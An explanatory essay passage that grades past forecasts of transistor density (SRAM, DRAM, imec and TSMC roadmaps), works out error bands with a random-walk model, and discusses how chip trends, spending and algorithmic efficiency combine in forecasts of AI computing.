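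Newer roadmaps give much later dates. The simple formula Huawei uses counts two transistors in an area of one gate pitch times one cell height. With imec's planned dimensions, it gives about 390 million transistors per square millimetre for A14 in 2028, and doesn't pass a billion until A3 in 2038. SemiWiki published a forecast of about 757 million by 2034, close to the 740 million that imec's dimensions give for A5 in 2035 or 2036. But the same forecast put stacked transistors at around 2029, and imec now plans them for about 2033.

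Veedrac's forecast was most wrong about SRAM, whose cells stopped shrinking soon afterward. In a review four years later, Veedrac admitted underestimating how important this would be. DRAM did slightly better than the forecast assumed, with density still doubling about once a decade. There has been little news of most of the new kinds of memory that were supposed to replace DRAM.

The claim that physics leaves much room for denser circuits is hard to grade because it has no date, but nothing since 2021 contradicts it. The claim about large systems has held up best. Veedrac imagined a company spending $10 billion on one machine to train a model, and Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana has since cost $35 billion. A forecaster could be wrong about density and still be right about the growth of AI computing, because most of that growth came from spending and chip design.

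### Error bands around the density trend

Of these forecasts, only Epoch AI's gave a range of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model provides such a range, with an error that grows with the number of years ahead. They built the model for costs, but the same calculation works for density.

For a forecaster in 2020 with 50 years of data and a doubling time of two and a half years, the central forecast is a 9-fold increase in transistor density by 2028. If density typically deviates from its trend by 10% a year, the 95% band runs from 5-fold to 17-fold. TSMC's processes and plans give about a 2-fold increase, far below the band. If the typical deviation is 25%, the band runs from 2-fold to 42-fold, and TSMC's figure is at the lower edge. A large deviation is plausible because density jumps when a new process arrives and stays flat in between. So the slowdown was either a break in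 the trend or a very unlikely run of low growth.

The result also depends on which past data the forecaster uses. With a 10% deviation and all the data since 1971, the central forecast for 2025 to 2038 is a 37-fold increase, with a band from about 16-fold to 80-fold. With only TSMC's record since 2020, it is a 4-fold increase, with a band from no growth to 16-fold. Imec's roadmap implies a 3.2-fold increase, which fits only the second forecast. Forecasters can't use the formula to decide whether the old data still apply. They need to know what has changed, such as that gate pitches have stopped shrinking and SRAM cells no longer shrink in step with logic.

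### From chips to AI

Forecasters have often used predictions about chips to predict AI. To do so, they have to combine at least three factors:

effective computing = spending × performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a better method needs for the same result. Transistor density affects only part of the second factor.

Performance per dollar also has a limit. Epoch AI cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast that the price of computation would level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. If performance per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, that would take about 35 years, so it is too early to test the predicted limit. The forecast's usefulness for the next decade depends almost entirely on the growth rate it assumes.

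Recent evidence gives more weight to the third factor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan noted that outside estimates of their training computation have usually been too high. Some of these models advanced the frontier with less than a ninth of the computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

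Kaplan speaks for one company, which knows its own models best and has an interest in how others measure progress. But the figures for training computation are hard to reconcile with a forecast in which AI stops improving when chips do. Hardware still matters, and Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods. A slowdown in chips could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, a delayed effect that none of these forecasts included.
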